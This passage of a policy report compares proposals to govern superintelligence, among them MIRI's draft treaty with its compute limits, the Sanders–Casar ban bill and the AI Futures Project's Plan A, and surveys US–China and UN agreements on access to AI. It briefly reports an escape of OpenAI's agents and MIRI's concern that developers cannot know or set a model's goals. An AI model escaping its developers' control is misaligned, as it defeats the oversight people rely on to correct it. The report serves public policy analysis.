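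A kill switch would help only if it worked faster than the copying and the host could not disconnect it. Any founder able to use it alone could also threaten to shut down the project in a dispute over prices. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse such switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The allies could then reduce the computing power available after a takeover, but the United States would still have its own chips.

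The United States could also exclude its partners without using military force. An export-control order like the one against Anthropic in June could bar foreign staff from the American half of the project, so a treaty would need to rule out such orders explicitly.

Keeping half the computing power outside the United States is probably the best of these protections, because the allies could continue to run the system if they had the weights. They would need six founders to unlock their stored copy, and there are eight besides the United States. An American takeover would then leave two rival projects instead of a monopoly, provided the allies acted quickly and their data centres could run without American help.

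Forethought proposes that members negotiate permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members also began with temporary terms and negotiated permanent ones later, but the temporary terms stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, and the United States expected its technological lead to shrink in the meantime. With AGI, the lead might grow. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any new terms that reduced its share.

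## A treaty against superintelligence, and what governments have agreed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about twenty years, thinks nobody should build it yet, whereas Forethought wants governments to build it together. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require the United States, China and as many other countries as possible to stop training more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

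MIRI's main worry is whether developers can control AI. They train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and MIRI argues that they have no dependable way to give a model goals or to find out what goals it has. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and MIRI points out that the nuclear industry has to guard against far smaller risks. MIRI also argues that if somebody did build a superintelligence that obeyed orders, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would probably control it.

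### What the draft would forbid

The draft limits the computation that anyone may use to train a model.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and a thousandth of the one in Forethought's plan. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded it, as would at least 50 other models that existed by mid-2025. MIRI set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

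Countries would also have to find their AI chips. Within 120 days, they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. A cluster of 16 could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. The US chip rule of November 2026 starts at a cluster about 47 times larger. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so connecting them with slow cables could help prevent it.

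Limits on computation would not be enough on their own. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes the upper limit of computation to train today will take less than the lower limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses could continue.

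MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Its main precedent for doing so is the American law on nuclear secrets, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this law violates freedom of speech. Banning people from teaching AI methods that thousands already know would be harder to defend in court and much harder to enforce.

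### Who could run what

An executive council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would keep a list of approved training methods and could propose new limits.

Suppose a university in Nairobi wants to train a Swahili model with 10²³ operations. It would have to show the technical body all its code and data and use only methods on the approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would come to the site, and either could refuse permission. Kenya could complain, but the complaint would go to the council, where Kenya has no seat. The technical body could make such approvals almost automatic for safe uses, but either council member could block that too.

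The draft leaves the owners of existing models to choose their customers and set their prices. Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips, but could still rent computing power from members. MIRI suggests that members could also cut off rented chips and API access if necessary.

The freeze would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. Goldstein and Salib argue against regulating prices because competitors can soon train models nearly as good as the leader's, but catching up would usually require a training run that the draft treaty forbids. The owners of the best models would compete only with each other and with open-weight models already in circulation, so the case for controlling their prices would be much stronger than it is now.

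The promise of continued access may also be out of date. MIRI judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence. It warned that this would change once a model could do much of the work of AI research, and that governments would then have to control how people used models as well as how companies trained them. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than those of 2025. Under a treaty signed next year, governments might have to take some of them away from at least some users, and the draft has no criteria for choosing which.

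A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. MIRI says this threat is central to the plan. It is also one of the plan's greatest dangers, since the suspected country might have nuclear weapons and the evidence might be wrong.

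### A permanent ban and a slower race

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and accuses developers of ignoring their own promises to stop if they could not operate their models safely.

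*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI that could overthrow the US government would also count. A system could meet the first test without greatly outperforming the best humans at anything, and it is unclear which humans it has to match. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the bill was announced, and its president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so people could lose models they already use if the definition is too loose.

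An American ban would not stop Chinese developers. MIRI estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it could not make China agree.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for forecasting, proposes delaying superintelligence instead of banning it. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out "Plan A", a year-by-year story in which the United States and China hold superintelligence back until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries would locate nearly all existing AI chips, take joint control of new ones and move them into data centres that both could inspect. In the early 2030s companies would train stronger models under a capability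 ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. The companies would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend years using those systems to learn how to control stronger ones.

Plan A addresses access much more fully than MIRI's draft. The new models would be available to everyone in the world, and Americans would receive a yearly payment linked to the supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that developers would have to publish their research so that other companies and countries could catch up. No small group would then control the only strong systems.

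Kokotajlo's smaller proposals include a limit on how developers divide their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Congress could pass that without waiting for China. It would stop a developer from reserving most of its computing power for improving its own models. But the developer could still keep its best model for its staff, as it could under the Vanderbilt neutrality rule.

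| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long without superintelligence | Until it is safe, possibly decades | Permanently | Until about 2040, or later if still unsafe |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | A new US agency | Each country regulates its own companies; the US and China agree on the ceiling |
| What people could use meanwhile | Existing models | Models outside the bill's definition | Steadily better models, up to the level of top experts |
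| Rules on access or price | Limits on selling chips to non-members | None in the sponsors' summary | Models open to all countries |

### Cheating, secrecy and lost benefits

MIRI's draft treaty describes superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a system meets that description. But the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count chips and computing operations. This presumption is easier to enforce than the bill's definition, although it would also apply to people with harmless aims.

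Both international plans depend on large data centres being hard to hide. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place, and probably 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects clusters below 100 to be difficult to find, but its proposed limit is 16.

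In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the two governments would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's initial declarations. He adds that the project's own assessment lists much of the necessary technology as unfinished or not yet started. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost only a few billion dollars, so governments could build and test it before they agreed on anything else. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also recommends early research and thinks some agreements could be verified. He warns, however, that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles.

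A more basic flaw in MIRI's draft treaty is that the council must approve each surprise inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret site. To compensate, the draft relies on both countries' spies and promises asylum to whistleblowers.

Plan A would publish AI research, while MIRI would ban the most important parts of it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publication could spread a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and inspecting big data centres would then achieve little. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, either could use it without the other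 noticing.

MIRI's approach seems safer if such a method is likely to exist, and Plan A's seems better if progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. Publication also does more to prevent a monopoly, because a company that can read its competitors' research can catch up faster.

People who want AI to advance quickly object that any delay would reduce wealth and let people die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in Plan A the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown. That forecast is very speculative, but a slowdown could bring large benefits without such extreme growth, since AI at the level of the best experts could still do a great deal of medical research. MIRI's draft would give up far more, because it would keep only today's general-purpose models and specialised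 tools, for up to several decades. That sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is as large as MIRI believes.

Critics also worry that a treaty could lead to authoritarian government. MIRI admits that officials could misuse the power to track chips and interview researchers, but argues that a race to build superintelligence would be worse, because the winner might gain unlimited power with hardly any public oversight.

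*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but giving no procedure for deciding what to do with it. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, and that governments handling disputes case by case would still be better off than they are now. That may be true of safety, but deciding case by case leaves a large gap on access, because a promise that everyone may use the models is hard to rely on when nobody knows who could suspend it.

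Neither group expects to succeed soon. MIRI says the political will for its treaty does not exist. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he says it is still good to recommend the right course to people who will probably not listen.

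### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The US government also announced a regular dialogue on AI. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with small steps like these, though the channel does not limit what either country may build.

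The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This makes official statements easy to misread. The Commerce Department's November chip rule, for example, is about remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology", meaning computing power that companies can already rent. If the two governments ever agree to limit "super intelligence", they will have to specify whether the term covers today's chatbots or only future systems.

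Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

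That agreement rests on Bessent's spoken account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account of the meeting, said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that somebody approved the system months earlier.

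None of the reported terms from either summit covers who may use AI or what it should cost. Access did change that week because of the US chip rule, which took effect on the day the two presidents met.

### The United Nations, New Delhi and Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report each year on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for all member states, first planned for July 2026 in Geneva. Its subjects include poorer countries' lack of AI capacity and the use of open models. Neither body can require a developer to sell access or a government to share computing power.

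The United States later turned against the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

A week or so later, India hosted a summit on AI in New Delhi. Close to 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The text is unusual in mentioning price. It calls for AI resources to become more affordable and accessible to all countries, and refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary and the declaration sets no price, quantity or deadline, which is probably why countries with such different policies could all endorse it.

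In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a permanent World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China promised to share its experience and products with developing countries. The proposal set out aims but did not oblige Chinese developers to supply anyone.

| | Does it bind anyone? | Access or price |
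|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | No reported legal obligation | Not in the reported terms |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | No; mostly spoken accounts | Not in the reported terms |
| UN panel and dialogue | No; they report and discuss | Capacity gaps and open models, but no price |
| New Delhi declaration | No; voluntary | Calls for affordable and wider access |
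| China's proposed organisation | Not as proposed | Promises to share, but no price |

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Trump repeated the message at the UN in September. The administration is still willing to negotiate directly with China and to endorse texts that leave it free to act. These positions are more consistent than they look, because the administration objects to bodies in which other countries could outvote it.

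### What countries without frontier developers want

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model, and many have little say in the rules. The UN's trade and development agency found in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were absent from the main international discussions of AI governance. Their governments mainly ask for computing power, training for their own engineers, money, and models that work in their languages. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a $60 billion African AI fund. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to give developing countries basic AI capacity, including affordable computing power. The $3 billion is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for one quarter.

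Most of the offers they have received are commercial. Under an executive order of July 2025, the United States promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Buyers get good technology but depend on a supplier that Washington can restrict, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June 2026. Chinese companies offer open-weight models, but a country that relies on them has no guarantee that the next model will also be open.

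The plans for superintelligence would offer these countries more, but others would set the terms. MIRI's draft would let members buy chips under supervision but give most of them no vote. Under Plan A, they would receive access to the models, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. This underrates the bargaining power of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could demand something in return for their part in making chips, though countries such as Kenya or Bolivia would have far less to bargain with.

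The preamble of MIRI's proposed treaty mentions the benefits of AI, but none of its articles gives a country a right to use models that others own. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI used as a model, promised more to countries without nuclear weapons. In return for their pledge not to acquire them, it recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed other members to help them obtain it, though many have complained ever since that the help was too small. Countries asked to accept inspections and give up frontier training could demand a right to use others' models, for example to buy any model that council members sell at home, at the same price.
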